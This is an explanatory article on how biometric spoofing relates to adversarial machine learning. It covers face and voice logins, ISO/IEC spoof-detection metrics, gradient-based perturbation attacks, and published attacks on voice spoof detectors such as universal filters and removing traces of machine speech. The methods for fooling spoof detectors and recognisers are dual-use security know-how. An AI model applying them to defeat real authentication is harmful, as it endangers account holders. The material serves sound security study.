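# Biometric spoofing and adversarial machine learning: how they relate and differ

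## How biometric systems decide, and how they are deceived

Biometric recognition is the automatic recognition of people by physical or behavioural traits, such as the face, fingerprints, iris, voice or gait. Phones use it in place of a passcode, banks use it to approve payments, and automated border gates use it to check travellers against their passports.

Biometric spoofing is an attempt to deceive such a system by presenting a fake trait to its sensor, such as a printed photo of the victim, a video on a screen or a moulded finger. Standards bodies call this a presentation attack and the fake object an artefact. Adversarial machine learning is a wider field that studies attacks on systems that learn from data. In its best-known attack, the attacker searches for an input that a trained model gets wrong, often one that a person could not tell from an ordinary input. Modern biometric systems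 contain trained models, so the two subjects overlap, and following a single login is the easiest way to see where.

### One login, step by step

When a customer sets up face login in a banking app, the app photographs her face and turns the photograph into a template, a list of numbers that represents her face. This step is called enrolment. When she later logs in, the camera takes a new picture and a face detector finds the face in it. Software rotates and scales the face so that the eyes lie on a horizontal line a fixed distance apart, and a neural network turns the result into a new template. The template's length depends on the network. In *Deeply Vulnerable*, Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017) tested three well-known networks, whose templates held 4,096, 256 and 128 numbers.

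The recogniser, the part that decides whose face this is, compares the new template with the enrolled one. All three networks in that study used the same measure, cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here A and B are the two templates, A · B is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and ‖A‖ is the length of A as a vector. Two templates that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. The recogniser accepts the customer if the score exceeds a threshold the operator set beforehand. Operators often choose the threshold by setting a tolerable false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that the recogniser wrongly accepts. With a stricter threshold, the recogniser accepts fewer strangers but rejects more genuine customers.

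An attack has to get through all of these steps. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) tested 100 T-shirts, each printed with a face, on eight people. Three face detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time, but they nearly always found the wearer's own face as well, and a system that picks the real face never compares the printed one. When the wearers covered their faces with their hands, the detectors found the real face in only about 8% of cases. The printed faces had already done well at the comparison step in earlier work on the same shirts, where two recognisers accepted about 99% of the attacks when the attacker knew the reference photo.

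Many systems therefore add a spoof detector, which estimates whether the sample comes from a live, genuine presentation. In the simplest arrangement, the customer gets into her account only if the recogniser matches the face to hers and the spoof detector classifies it as live.

### Why a recogniser accepts a good photo

One model cannot do both jobs because a useful recogniser must give the same answer for the same person in poor light, at an angle, or through a cheap camera, so its developers train it to disregard such differences. A photo of the customer differs from the customer in much the same ways: the colours shift a little, the light falls differently, and some detail is lost. Mohammadi and colleagues found that deep networks not trained to detect spoofs compensate for the difference between a live face and a spoof and give both similar scores. The networks consistently accepted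 more than 90% of the attacks, and often more than 98%.

The same study cites the European research project TABULA RASA, which found that more accurate recognisers tended to be more vulnerable. Ibsen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from published tests with prints and screens, in which recognisers mostly accepted over 90% of attacks. The notable exception, an older statistical method, also rejected many genuine users at the same threshold. Part of the pattern is therefore unsurprising, since a recogniser that often rejects genuine users will also often reject photographs of them. The comparisons also cover only a handful of recognisers, so they show a tendency at most.

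Raising the threshold works against a poor likeness. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) reports scores for attackers who used makeup to look like someone else. On average these attackers scored 0.168, much closer to the 0.057 of strangers than to the 0.945 of genuine users. With the threshold set for an FMR of 1%, the recogniser matched 17% of the attacks; at 0.1% it matched 6%, at 0.01% it matched 2%, and at 0.001% none. That last step also raised the share of genuine comparisons that failed from under 0.1% to more than 6%. A higher threshold does not help in the same way against a good photo, because its score lies among the genuine ones.

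Photos are also cheap to print, and attackers can find them on social media, as *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) points out. The consumer organisation Which? reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that a flat printed photo of the owner fooled 133 of the 208 phones (64%) its laboratories have tested since October 2022. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) covers phones tested since June 2023 and still on sale. A photo of the owner unlocked 92 of those 133 phones (69%), compared with 43% of phones tested three years earlier. These tests used whole phones, with whatever spoof detection the makers had built in, so they show what a thief with a printed photo would face.

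iPhones generally resisted the printed photo, and Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* puts this down to Face ID's depth sensing. A sheet of paper is flat and a face is not. Other spoof detectors look for other physical differences, and Kong, Wang and Li (2022), in *Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, survey a long list of them. Some examine the fine texture of the image. Some measure the faint colour changes that the pulse causes in skin, and one method checks that the pulse in the face agrees with the pulse in a fingertip. Others flash the screen and study the reflection, or play a sound through the phone's speaker and analyse the echo. Where the system has only an ordinary camera image to go on, the spoof detector is now usually a neural network that has learned from examples of live faces and spoofs.

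### Impersonation and concealment

In impersonation, an attacker wants the system to take him for a particular person, as the thief with the photo does. In concealment, which many authors call obfuscation, he wants the system not to recognise him at all, as someone on a watch list might when walking past a camera. Evans, Marcel and colleagues, in *Guest Editorial*, use "spoofing" only for impersonation and call concealment "evasion". This can confuse anyone who moves between the two fields, because in adversarial machine learning "evasion" covers any attack that alters the input to a trained model, whatever its aim.

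People may have innocent reasons to conceal their identity from a biometric system. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing spoof detection, mentions a person who is forced to unlock a device and wants it to stay locked.

Impersonation is usually harder than obfuscation, because an impostor's template has to be close to one particular enrolled template, while the template of someone hiding their identity only has to be far enough from their own enrolled one. Some artefacts suit one aim better than the other. Kong and colleagues classify prints, screens and full masks as impersonation, and glasses, make-up, tattoos and wigs as obfuscation. The division is loose, though, since the make-up attacks described above were attempts at impersonation.

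### Counting the errors

The standard defines two error rates for a spoof detector. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector rejects. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that it accepts as genuine, calculated separately for each type of artefact.

Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 genuine presentations and 200 attacks, 50 with each of four artefacts. The detector rejects 30 of the genuine presentations, so its BPCER is 3%. The attacks come out as follows (the figures are invented):

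| Artefact | Attacks | Accepted as genuine | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Video on a screen | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Paper mask | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| All together | 200 | 20 | 10% |

No attacker has the 10% chance of success shown in the last row. An attacker with a paper mask succeeds far less often, and one with a silicone mask gets past the detector more than a third of the time. Attackers can be expected to choose the artefact that works. ISO/IEC illustrates this with two imaginary systems and ten types of artefact. One system detects every attack with nine of the types and none with the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. The other catches 85% of attacks with each type. The standard ranks the first system lower for security, because anyone who discovers the tenth artefact can defeat it every time. The first system would be better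 if something else kept that artefact out.

Research papers often combine the two rates into the average classification error rate (ACER), which is the mean of APCER and BPCER. The standard does not define this metric. In the example, ACER is 19.5% with the silicone mask's APCER and 6.5% with the pooled APCER of 10%, so a reader has to check which APCER was used.

To impersonate someone, an attacker must get past the spoof detector and also match the victim's template. If the recogniser matches 12 of the 18 silicone masks that got past the detector to the intended victim, the complete system has accepted 12 of 50 attacks. Its impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) for silicone masks is then 24%. The FMR measures false matches when no one is trying to spoof the system. If the recogniser compares each of the 1,000 genuine samples with a stranger's template and accepts one, the FMR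 is 0.1%. A phone can therefore have a very low FMR and still unlock for a photograph.

A system could reduce its IAPAR to zero by rejecting everyone. The 2023 edition of the standard therefore adds a relative rate, the sum of IAPAR and the share of genuine users the system rejects at the same threshold. In the make-up study, this sum was 2.2% with the threshold set for an FMR of 0.01%, and 6.3% at the strictest setting, where every attack failed.

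The zero for printed photos in the table is also somewhat uncertain. If the true rate were 6% and the attempts were independent, all 50 would still fail about one time in twenty. The rates also do not carry over to artefacts that the laboratory did not try. ISO/IEC notes that tens of thousands of types of fake finger could easily be defined with present materials, and that even hundreds of thousands of presentations would not establish how a detector handles the next new material. A more skilled tester may also get a higher rate from the same type of artefact.

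### Searching for an input that the model gets wrong

An adversarial attacker starts from the model's own arithmetic. Write x for an image, f for the model and t for the answer that the attacker wants. A loss L(f(x), t) is a number that is large when the model's answer is far from t and small when it is close. Developers use a loss in training, where they hold the images fixed and adjust the model to bring the loss down. The attacker holds the model fixed and adjusts the image:

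minimise L(f(x + δ), t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The adversarial perturbation δ is a list with one small change for every value in the image, and ε limits its size. Size can mean the largest change to any single value, or the length of the whole list as a vector. The limit is meant to keep the altered image looking like the original. Against a face recogniser, t can be the victim's template and the loss can be 1 minus the cosine similarity. For concealment, the attacker instead maximises the loss for the correct answer. Adversarial perturbations took hold in 2013, when groups led by Szegedy and by Biggio independently developed attacks that used them, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. Szegedy's group used a slightly different formulation, looking for the smallest change that produced the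 wrong answer.

To solve the problem efficiently, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each value in the image increased slightly. The sign of each number shows whether to raise or lower that value, and its size shows how much the change will matter. A small change δ to the image changes the loss by roughly δ · g, where g is the gradient. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every value by the full ε in the direction that lowers the loss, which lowers it by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in g. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, so many changes, each too faint to see, can add up to a large change in the system's output.

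This single step is the fast gradient sign method. It relies on an approximation that holds only close to the original image, so a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the result back within the limit if it goes outside.

This assumes that the attacker has the model and can compute its gradient. An attack with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. Outsiders seldom have such knowledge of a commercial system, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system holds up against the worst possible opponent. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals but may still be able to send it inputs and use its scores, or even its decisions alone, to estimate how to change the input. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks of this kind typically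 need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is few for an online service but many for a login that locks after a few failures.

The other black-box route needs no queries. The attacker builds the perturbation against a substitute model and then tries it on the target. If it works there too, the attack transfers. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes black-box attacks on face verification this way. Several researchers have observed that models trained for the same task have partly overlapping decision boundaries, which would explain why attacks transfer as often as they do, though an attacker cannot count on it in any given case.

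Carlini and Wagner used an adversarial perturbation to attack speech recognition software, an example described in the NIST taxonomy. They started with a recording and computed a very similar waveform that the software transcribed as whatever sentence they had chosen.

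## What the definitions and threat models say

If Carlini and Wagner had aimed their waveform at a voice login, whether it was a spoof would have depended on how it reached the software. Playing it through a loudspeaker to the phone's microphone would have been a presentation attack, but passing it to the software as a file would not, because the file would have bypassed the microphone. Either way, it would have been an adversarial attack, because they computed it against a model.

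### Two definitions

The official definition of a presentation attack is in the framework part of the standard, while the testing part defines the error rates. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines it as a presentation to the biometric capture subsystem, which includes the sensor, "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2016), has almost the same wording. The definition depends on where the attack enters the system and what the attacker wants, regardless of how the attacker made or chose what is presented.

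In the framework, whatever an attacker presents is a "presentation attack instrument". The attacker may not have made anything, since the examples include traits from dead bodies and a person's own deliberately altered fingerprints. An "artefact" is more narrowly defined as an artificial object that presents a copy of a biometric trait or a synthetic biometric pattern. Spectacles with a printed pattern are plainly an instrument, but they fit the definition of an artefact awkwardly because they copy nobody's face.

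The series covers only attacks on a sensor that is working properly. It excludes attackers who replace or tamper with the camera or intercept its signal. It also leaves out face morphing, in which someone enrols with a picture blended from two people so that both can match it later, although the methods for measuring performance are similar.

The definition depends on the attacker's goal, so a spoof detector cannot apply it directly. ISO/IEC notes that detection "cannot infer the biometric capture subject's intent". If one woman wears brightly patterned spectacles because she likes them, and another wears an identical pair because someone computed the pattern to confuse the recogniser, the camera may record much the same thing, but only the second case is an attack. The two current parts of the standard also define a genuine presentation slightly differently. The framework includes any presentation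 made without the goal of interfering, while the testing part requires one made in the way the system's policy intends. A customer who ignores a request to take off her glasses might therefore meet the first definition but not the second. Laboratories avoid most of these problems because they know which of their testers are attacking.

Definitions of adversarial examples do not mention a sensor. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified input that "induces misclassification or misbehavior of a machine learning model at deployment time", and add elsewhere that such inputs resemble the original. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, describes adversarial examples as "carefully-perturbed input samples" meant to mislead a model when it is in use. On this narrow reading, an input is adversarial if someone altered it to make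 a model err, usually by searching for an alteration that works.

### Four combinations

Biometric spoofing is defined by where the attack enters the system, and an adversarial example by how the attacker arrived at the input, so an attack can meet both definitions, only one, or neither.

| | Enters through the sensor | Enters behind the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker searched against a model** | Spectacles with a computed pattern: presentation attack and adversarial attack | Perturbed image file fed to the software: adversarial attack only |
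| **Attacker did not search against a model** | Ordinary mask of the victim: presentation attack only | Deepfake video fed to the software: neither, in the narrow sense |

A deepfake is a synthetic picture or video, often one in which a neural network has put the victim's face on someone else. An attacker who feeds it to a banking app in place of the camera's signal is attacking the app, but he presents nothing to a sensor and may never have tested the video against any model the bank uses. This is usually called an injection attack, and the standards bodies treat it separately from presentation attacks. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a proposal for a further standard, leaves presentation attack testing to the existing series. It acknowledges that a spoof detector may help to stop injected fakes, since a deepfake can contain visible flaws however it is delivered.

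The word "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" refers to a method of training, not an attack on a system. One network is trained to produce images and another to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. Some deepfakes are made this way, but a deepfake is adversarial in the sense of the table only if the attacker adjusts it until a recogniser or spoof detector, or a substitute for one, gives the output he wants.

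A small change of tactics can also move an attack to a different cell. The same deepfake becomes a presentation attack if the attacker shows it to the camera on a tablet. If the attacker prints a perturbed image and holds it up to the camera, the attack is both a presentation attack and an adversarial one, provided the perturbation survives printing.

Some surveys of face attacks lack categories for all four combinations. Kong and colleagues divide attacks into physical and digital, and count glasses as physical. Their digital attacks are identity swaps, transferred expressions, edited attributes such as hair colour, and entirely synthetic faces. When an attacker injects one of these without searching against a model, it belongs in the lower right of the table. A pixel perturbation computed against the recogniser fits none of their four digital types, although it is the standard example in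 adversarial machine learning.

### A detector with two measurements

An invented example shows why it matters whether the attacker searched. Suppose a spoof detector computes two numbers from each image. The residue v measures traces that printing leaves, such as dots of ink and lost skin texture, and a plain print of the customer's face has v = 0.8. The number n measures the strength of a faint pattern that has nothing to do with whether a face is live. The detector gives it weight anyway, perhaps because one camera took most of the live pictures in the training data and left that pattern in them. It computes

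spoof score = v − 2n

and rejects any image that scores 0.4 or more.

| Presentation | v | n | Spoof score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain print | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Rejected |
| Print on better material | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Accepted |
| Plain print with added pattern | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.3 | Accepted |

Both successful prints score 0.3, so an operator who saw only the scores could not tell them apart. The print on better material gets through because it looks more like a live face. The patterned print still has all its ink dots and would look like a print to anyone who examined it. Its maker has found a feature that lowers the score but has nothing to do with being alive. He could find it quickly from the gradient, because a small increase in n lowers the score twice as much as an equal reduction in v.

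An attacker can also combine the two approaches. A print with v = 0.5 and no pattern scores 0.5, and a plain print with a weak pattern of n = 0.1 scores 0.6, so the detector rejects both. A print with both v = 0.5 and n = 0.1 scores 0.3 and passes.

If the developers discover the pattern and retrain the detector so that the score is simply v, the patterned print scores 0.8 again and fails, but the print on better material still scores 0.3 and passes. If they instead keep the old formula and add a depth sensor, the sensor adds 0.5 to the score of anything flat and nothing to that of a real face. Both prints then score 0.8 and fail. Improving the paper further won't help, because even a print with v = 0 would still fail with a score of 0.5. However, the maker of the patterned print can strengthen the pattern to n = 0.5, which lowers its score to 0.3, so it passes despite the 0.5 added by the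 depth sensor.

The attacker may not be able to reach n = 0.5 in practice, because printing a digital image and photographing the print, a process called recapture, tends to weaken a perturbation. If the camera records only half of the perturbation's strength, he has to print it at 1.0 to get the same result, and at that strength it may spoil the match with the customer's face. A real spoof detector also has far more than two inputs, and nobody has a list of which ones behave like n.

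### Knowledge, visibility, transfer and remedy

An ordinary spoof exploits a sensor that does not record what distinguishes the fake from the person, or a detector that has not learned to use that difference. An adversarial attack exploits the way the model turns its input into an answer, so it can succeed even when the sensor has recorded the difference clearly. Vassilev and colleagues mention one possible reason this works in computer vision, which is that models rely on features that do not correspond to human perception.

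Spoofing and adversarial attacks require different knowledge. Kong and colleagues observe that people without expertise can easily carry out print and screen attacks, while a good mask requires the victim's three-dimensional facial data and specialised fabrication. None of these attacks requires knowledge of the target system's internals. *Realistic Fingerprint Presentation Attacks Based on an Adversarial Approach* (2023) gives this as the reason presentation attacks are so prevalent in practice. To compute an adversarial pattern, an attacker needs the model itself, a usable substitute, or many outputs from the real system. Making fake fingers still takes expertise, which ISO/IEC accounts for in the term "attack potential", covering the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation.

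Whether an attack is visible depends on who is looking and at what. A man in a silicone mask may seem odd to a guard standing beside him, yet look normal on the guard's screen. The perturbation in an image file is usually too faint to notice, but *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2021) distinguishes imperceptible adversarial images from ones that are visibly altered but look natural. An attacker at a phone login with nobody watching has little reason to hide the pattern from people, so a threat model that limits the pattern's size may not describe him well. At a border gate with an officer on duty, he has to be much more careful. ISO/IEC notes that the ease of deceiving a system at the point of capture has already limited the use of biometrics in unsupervised settings.

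A good mask should work against many recognisers because it reproduces the victim's features, which they all have to respond to. Spoof detectors vary more, and a flat print that passes an ordinary camera may fail against a depth sensor. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that attributes the transfer of perturbations between models to how vulnerable the target model is in general and how complex the attacker's substitute model is. They also describe universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to most images and that transfer between networks with different architectures. An attacker can prepare such a pattern once and use it repeatedly, as with a fake-finger material that works on many scanners.

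A designer can add hardware to defend against prints. Kong and colleagues describe detectors that use near-infrared or thermal images, and one that used radio signals to identify prints, screens and masks with high accuracy. The usual defenses against perturbations change the model, most commonly by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels, which tends to reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The toy detector needed both kinds of defense because neither could replace the other.

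### One threat model for both

*Adversarial biometric recognition* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2015) reviews earlier work on biometric security using a framework from adversarial machine learning. The framework, which Biggio and Roli later set out in detail, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge of the system, and capability, meaning what the attacker can alter. It also fits a spoofing attack, such as a thief using a printed photo, fairly well.

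The framework calls his goal an integrity violation, meaning that he wants the system to make an error in his favour while it keeps working normally for everyone else. Other attackers might want to make the system unusable for its legitimate users (an availability violation) or to extract private information from it (a privacy violation). The framework also separates attackers who need one particular wrong answer from those for whom any wrong answer will do. In a biometric system, the first kind of attack is impersonation and the second is concealment. The framework part of the ISO/IEC standard includes an intermediate case, an impostor who wants to be recognised as someone enrolled but does not care whom.

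Vassilev and colleagues call an attack targeted when the attacker seeks a particular wrong answer, whereas Biggio and Roli use the term for attacks directed at particular samples, such as those of one user. Biggio and Roli note that the two uses can be confused.

They divide knowledge into four components: the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. The white-box attacker of the previous section knows all four. An attacker who knows only some of them can collect similar data and train a substitute model. They doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge, because even a black-box attacker knows what task the model performs and has to know which changes will affect it. In their example, adding code that never runs will not change the decision of a malware detector that watches what a program does when it runs. Similarly, the computed pattern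 on the print would be useless against a detector that measured only depth.

The thief knows that the phone compares faces, and he has a picture of the owner. The picture may be the most valuable knowledge for a biometric attack. It does not fit neatly under any of the four components, although an enrolled template plays a role similar to that of training data.

Capability covers whether the attacker can influence the data the model learns from or only the inputs it receives later, and what limits there are on his changes. A malware writer, for instance, can alter the program only in ways that leave it working. The thief controls only what is in front of the camera, so his attack is a form of evasion. Putting the three parts together gives an optimisation problem, which for a single input is

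maximise A(x′; θ) over x′ in Φ(x)

Here x is the attacker's starting sample, Φ(x) is the set of everything he can turn it into, θ is what he knows, and A measures how well the altered sample x′ serves his goal. The perturbation problem in the previous section is a special case in which Φ(x) contains every image within ε of the original and A is high when the loss is low. For a presentation attack, Φ(x) is the set of samples the sensor would record from all the objects the attacker could make and hold up to it. This set is hard to describe mathematically, but it includes samples produced by a print, a mask or a pair of patterned glasses. The thief's photo also produces one of these samples, which he tried without solving an optimization problem.

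Biggio and colleagues used the framework to make a more effective face spoof. Russu, one of the co-authors, illustrates the method in a doctoral thesis, *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), using a client who had three stored templates. The attacker solves an optimisation problem to compute a single attack face from three spoofed pictures of the client. In the system Russu describes, the matcher compares the new face with each stored template and then combines the scores.

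A computed face could gain from this. In an invented example where the system averages its scores, a photo that matches one template at 0.9 and the other two at 0.3 gets 0.5 overall, while a computed face that matches all three at 0.7 gets 0.7. If the system kept only the highest score, the photo would score higher, at 0.9 against 0.7.

A face computed in this way and held up to a camera belongs in the same cell as the patterned spectacles, even though it is made from ordinary spoofs. The second example in the 2015 article goes beyond the presentation stage. It involves a face recogniser that updates its stored templates from the samples it accepts, and a poisoning attack in which the attacker uses those updates to corrupt the templates.

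### Whether one field contains the other

Biggio and Roli include biometric spoofing in their early history of adversarial machine learning, which they recount mainly to correct the belief that the field began in 2014 with deep networks. They date its first seminal work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to an email could mislead a spam filter. They add that "even earlier" Matsumoto and colleagues had deceived biometric systems with fake fingerprints made of plastic-like materials, which makes the fake fingerprints more a forerunner than a founding work. Vassilev and colleagues begin their account of evasion attacks in 1988 with theoretical work by Kearns and Li, then move to the spam filters without mentioning fake fingerprints.

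Spam filters are a better argument for a shared field than the dates are. Spammers misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words common in legitimate mail. Misspelling removes evidence that the message is spam, as better material removes evidence that a fake print is fake. Adding harmless words leaves the evidence in place but outweighs it with something irrelevant, as the pattern does. Adversarial machine learning included both tricks from the beginning, and nobody proposed studying them separately.

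Vassilev and colleagues go further in this direction than their definition suggests. Under white-box evasion they include "physically realizable attacks", such as printed spectacle frames that make a face recogniser miss the wearer or mistake him for someone else, and stickers that make a model misread a road sign. Attackers design these by searching for patterns that cause the model to err. In a separate passage on real-world evasion, they describe more than 80,000 attempts to fool identity checks that the verification company ID.me found in the second half of 2020. The people behind them wore masks or used deepfakes or other people's pictures and videos, which are mostly ordinary spoofing methods. The same passage describes a man who, according to US prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driving licences verified.

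A wig or another person's photo does not seem to be a modified version of an original input that it closely resembles. The taxonomy therefore uses "evasion" broadly, for any input intended to make a deployed model err, alongside its narrower account of adversarial examples. The broad sense is also more useful in practice, because research limited to optimised inputs would miss some real attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation.

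Many biometrics researchers treat the two subjects as separate. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, list spoof attacks and adversarial attacks as distinct security problems, alongside the reconstruction of faces or fingerprints from stored templates. A fake finger can also deceive a matcher that compares ridges by fixed rules rather than learning from data. NIST's definition of adversarial machine learning covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems. On that definition, whether using a fake finger counts as adversarial machine learning could depend on how the manufacturer wrote the matching software, which seems an odd criterion.

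The testing part of the standard provides a stronger case for separation. Its error rates apply to particular types of artefact, and the samples have to come from real presentations. According to ISO/IEC, even slight changes to a system's hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. Automated testing is often impossible because many systems have extra sensors, and it is generally impractical to record all their signals in sync and replay them. Research on perturbations, by contrast, depends on running a model repeatedly on stored inputs. A gradient attack that takes hundreds of steps has no direct equivalent when each step requires casting another silicone finger.

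This difference in method explains why a laboratory that tests phones works so differently from a group that attacks image classifiers, but it is weaker evidence that the problems differ in principle. ISO/IEC considers it valid for a security test to assume that the attacker always has artefacts of the best possible quality, and it defines a version of APCER for the most successful artefact type within a given attack potential. Adversarial researchers also report the worst result they can find under a limit. Their limit, ε, caps the size of the change, whereas attack potential limits the attacker's skill and resources.

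The standard even has a section on iterative testing to identify effective artefacts. A tester who prints the face on twenty kinds of paper and keeps the one with the lowest spoof score is searching for an input that fools the detector, slowly and without a gradient. With the toy detector above, he would probably find the better material, but he would find the pattern only if one of his papers happened to carry it.

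## Digital experiments on spoof detectors

The tester with twenty kinds of paper gets one score for each print he makes. If he could send image files straight to the spoof detector, he could try thousands of variations without printing anything. With a copy of the model, he could use its gradient to avoid trying most of them. Much of the research on attacking spoof detectors is done this way, with files on a researcher's computer. These experiments show clearly what a detector's decision depends on. They are weaker evidence of what a criminal could do, because a criminal often can't send files to the detector.

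Much of this work concerns voice. A voice login has the same two parts as a face login, and its spoof detector looks for signs that a machine produced the speech. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) rebuilt several strong detectors from ASVspoof 2019, a public challenge in spotting fake speech, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. Every detector was vulnerable in white-box tests, and perturbations computed against one detector also worked against others.

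In attacks of this type, the attacker has to compute new noise for each recording, and a slight distortion or shift in time can stop the noise from working.

### One filter for one kind of fake

Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, looked for a change that an attacker could compute once and then apply to any sentence. They used a filter, which replaces each point of the sound wave with a weighted sum of the points around it. The attacker chooses the list of weights m to solve

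maximise Σᵢ CM(sᵢ ∗ m) over m

Here the sᵢ are fake utterances from the same speech generator, ∗ stands for applying the filter, and CM is the spoof detector's score, which is higher for speech that seems genuine. The attacker follows the gradient as before, but a single filter m has to work for all the utterances. The filters had between 65 and 4,097 weights, far fewer than the 48,000 values in three seconds of speech sampled 16,000 times a second.

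The problem as written has no limit like ε, so the filter could distort the speech until it no longer sounded like the victim. Panariello and colleagues therefore start from a filter that barely changes the sound, with a central weight of 1 and small random values elsewhere, and reset the central weight to 1 after every update. The attacker can also control distortion through the filter's length. A longer filter gives the attacker more freedom to alter the speech but adds audible reverberation.

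The ASVspoof 2019 data contain fake speech from 19 generators. The team trained three detectors on speech from six of the generators. For each of the other thirteen, they computed a separate filter from half of that generator's utterances and tested it on the rest. RawNet2 works directly on the sound wave, and AASIST is a stronger design that builds on RawNet2. The third detector starts from wav2vec 2.0, a network that learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings through self-supervised learning.

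They measured the damage with the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of spoofs a detector accepts equals the share of genuine samples it rejects. The table gives the highest EER, in per cent, over the seven filter lengths they tried.

| Filter computed against | Tested on AASIST | Tested on RawNet2 | Tested on the self-supervised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
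| AASIST | 13.9 | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| RawNet2 | 2.4 | 22.0 | 1.8 |
| Self-supervised detector | 0.2 | 12.0 | 12.3 |

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector raised its error rate by a factor of seven to twenty. The filters' effects on other detectors varied much more. RawNet2 did badly against every filter, and one computed against AASIST degraded it more than the one computed against RawNet2 itself. The filter computed against the self-supervised detector made the fakes easier for AASIST to catch.

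The black-box figures also overstate the attack's success, since an attacker who cannot test against the target does not know which filter length will work best on it. If the attacker chose the length that most raised the EER on their own copy of AASIST, the EER would be 11.2% on RawNet2 and 0.2% on the self-supervised detector, which is lower than with no filter.

One filter, computed against RawNet2 for a single generator, sharply weakened the sound in five frequency bands. Panariello and colleagues interpret these as the bands where RawNet2 finds that generator's traces. If they are right, an attacker who searches against a model can end up removing real evidence of a fake. The filter would act like the better printing material in the toy example, lowering the residue v and leaving the irrelevant pattern n alone.

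### Getting past the recogniser too

An impostor also has to match the victim's voice, so Panariello and colleagues added a speaker recogniser's scores to each detector's. They attacked these combined systems with filters of 257 weights, the most damaging length on average. The filters raised the combined EER from 1.2% to 11.2% with AASIST and from 2.6% to 7.0% with RawNet2. With the self-supervised detector, it rose from 1.5% to 1.6%, although filters of the same length had raised that detector's own EER to 6.8%.

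The team thinks this is probably because fooling the more complex detector takes more distortion, which spoils the match with the victim's voice. The result is encouraging for builders of such systems, but it rests on one self-supervised detector, which was also trained on more data than the challenge rules allowed the others. The team acknowledges that the combined EER also depends on how many of the test's impostors use fakes and how many are ordinary strangers.

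*Malacopula*, from an overlapping group of researchers, has the opposite aim. Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, started from fake speech and altered it so that the recogniser would match it to the victim more strongly. For a fake utterance x and a genuine recording y of the victim, they solve

minimise 1 − cos(f(MC(x)), f(y))

where f turns speech into a template and MC is the alteration. This is the same impersonation loss as for faces. MC is more flexible than a Malafide filter. It raises the sound wave to several powers, filters each result separately and adds them up, so it can create frequencies that were missing from the original, whereas an ordinary filter can only strengthen or weaken those already there. The attacker needs a new MC for each victim and each generator.

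The group computed these alterations against one recogniser, used a second to choose the best version, and tested on a third. All three made more errors than with the plain fakes, and the first was affected most. But AASIST, which was not used to compute the alterations, detected the altered speech better than the plain fakes for almost every generator. Estimated sound quality fell from typical scores of about 3 to 4 for plain fakes to between 1 and 2. The recordings were made in clean, controlled conditions, and Todisco and colleagues point out that the alteration resembles background or line noise, so it might be harder to detect on a bad connection.

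A change computed against only the spoof detector or only the recogniser can therefore make the attack less likely to fool the other. The Malafide filter can be computed without the recogniser because the fake voice already matches the victim, and it still matches as long as the filter changes it only slightly.

### Without the detector's gradient

Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, doubt that transfer would help a real attacker. They attribute the high transfer rates in earlier work to small sets of fragile detectors and to attackers who had some knowledge of the target. The *Malafide* results partly support their view, since RawNet2 accounts for most of the successful transfer.

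Their own attack uses no spoof detector. They asked which differences between human and machine speech any detector would be likely to learn, then removed them with ordinary sound processing. For instance, the silences in generated speech are too clean, while real recordings contain breathing and room echo. Other steps deal with machine noise and the balance between low and high frequencies. A final step uses a gradient from the researchers' own speaker recogniser to bring the fake closer to the victim's voice.

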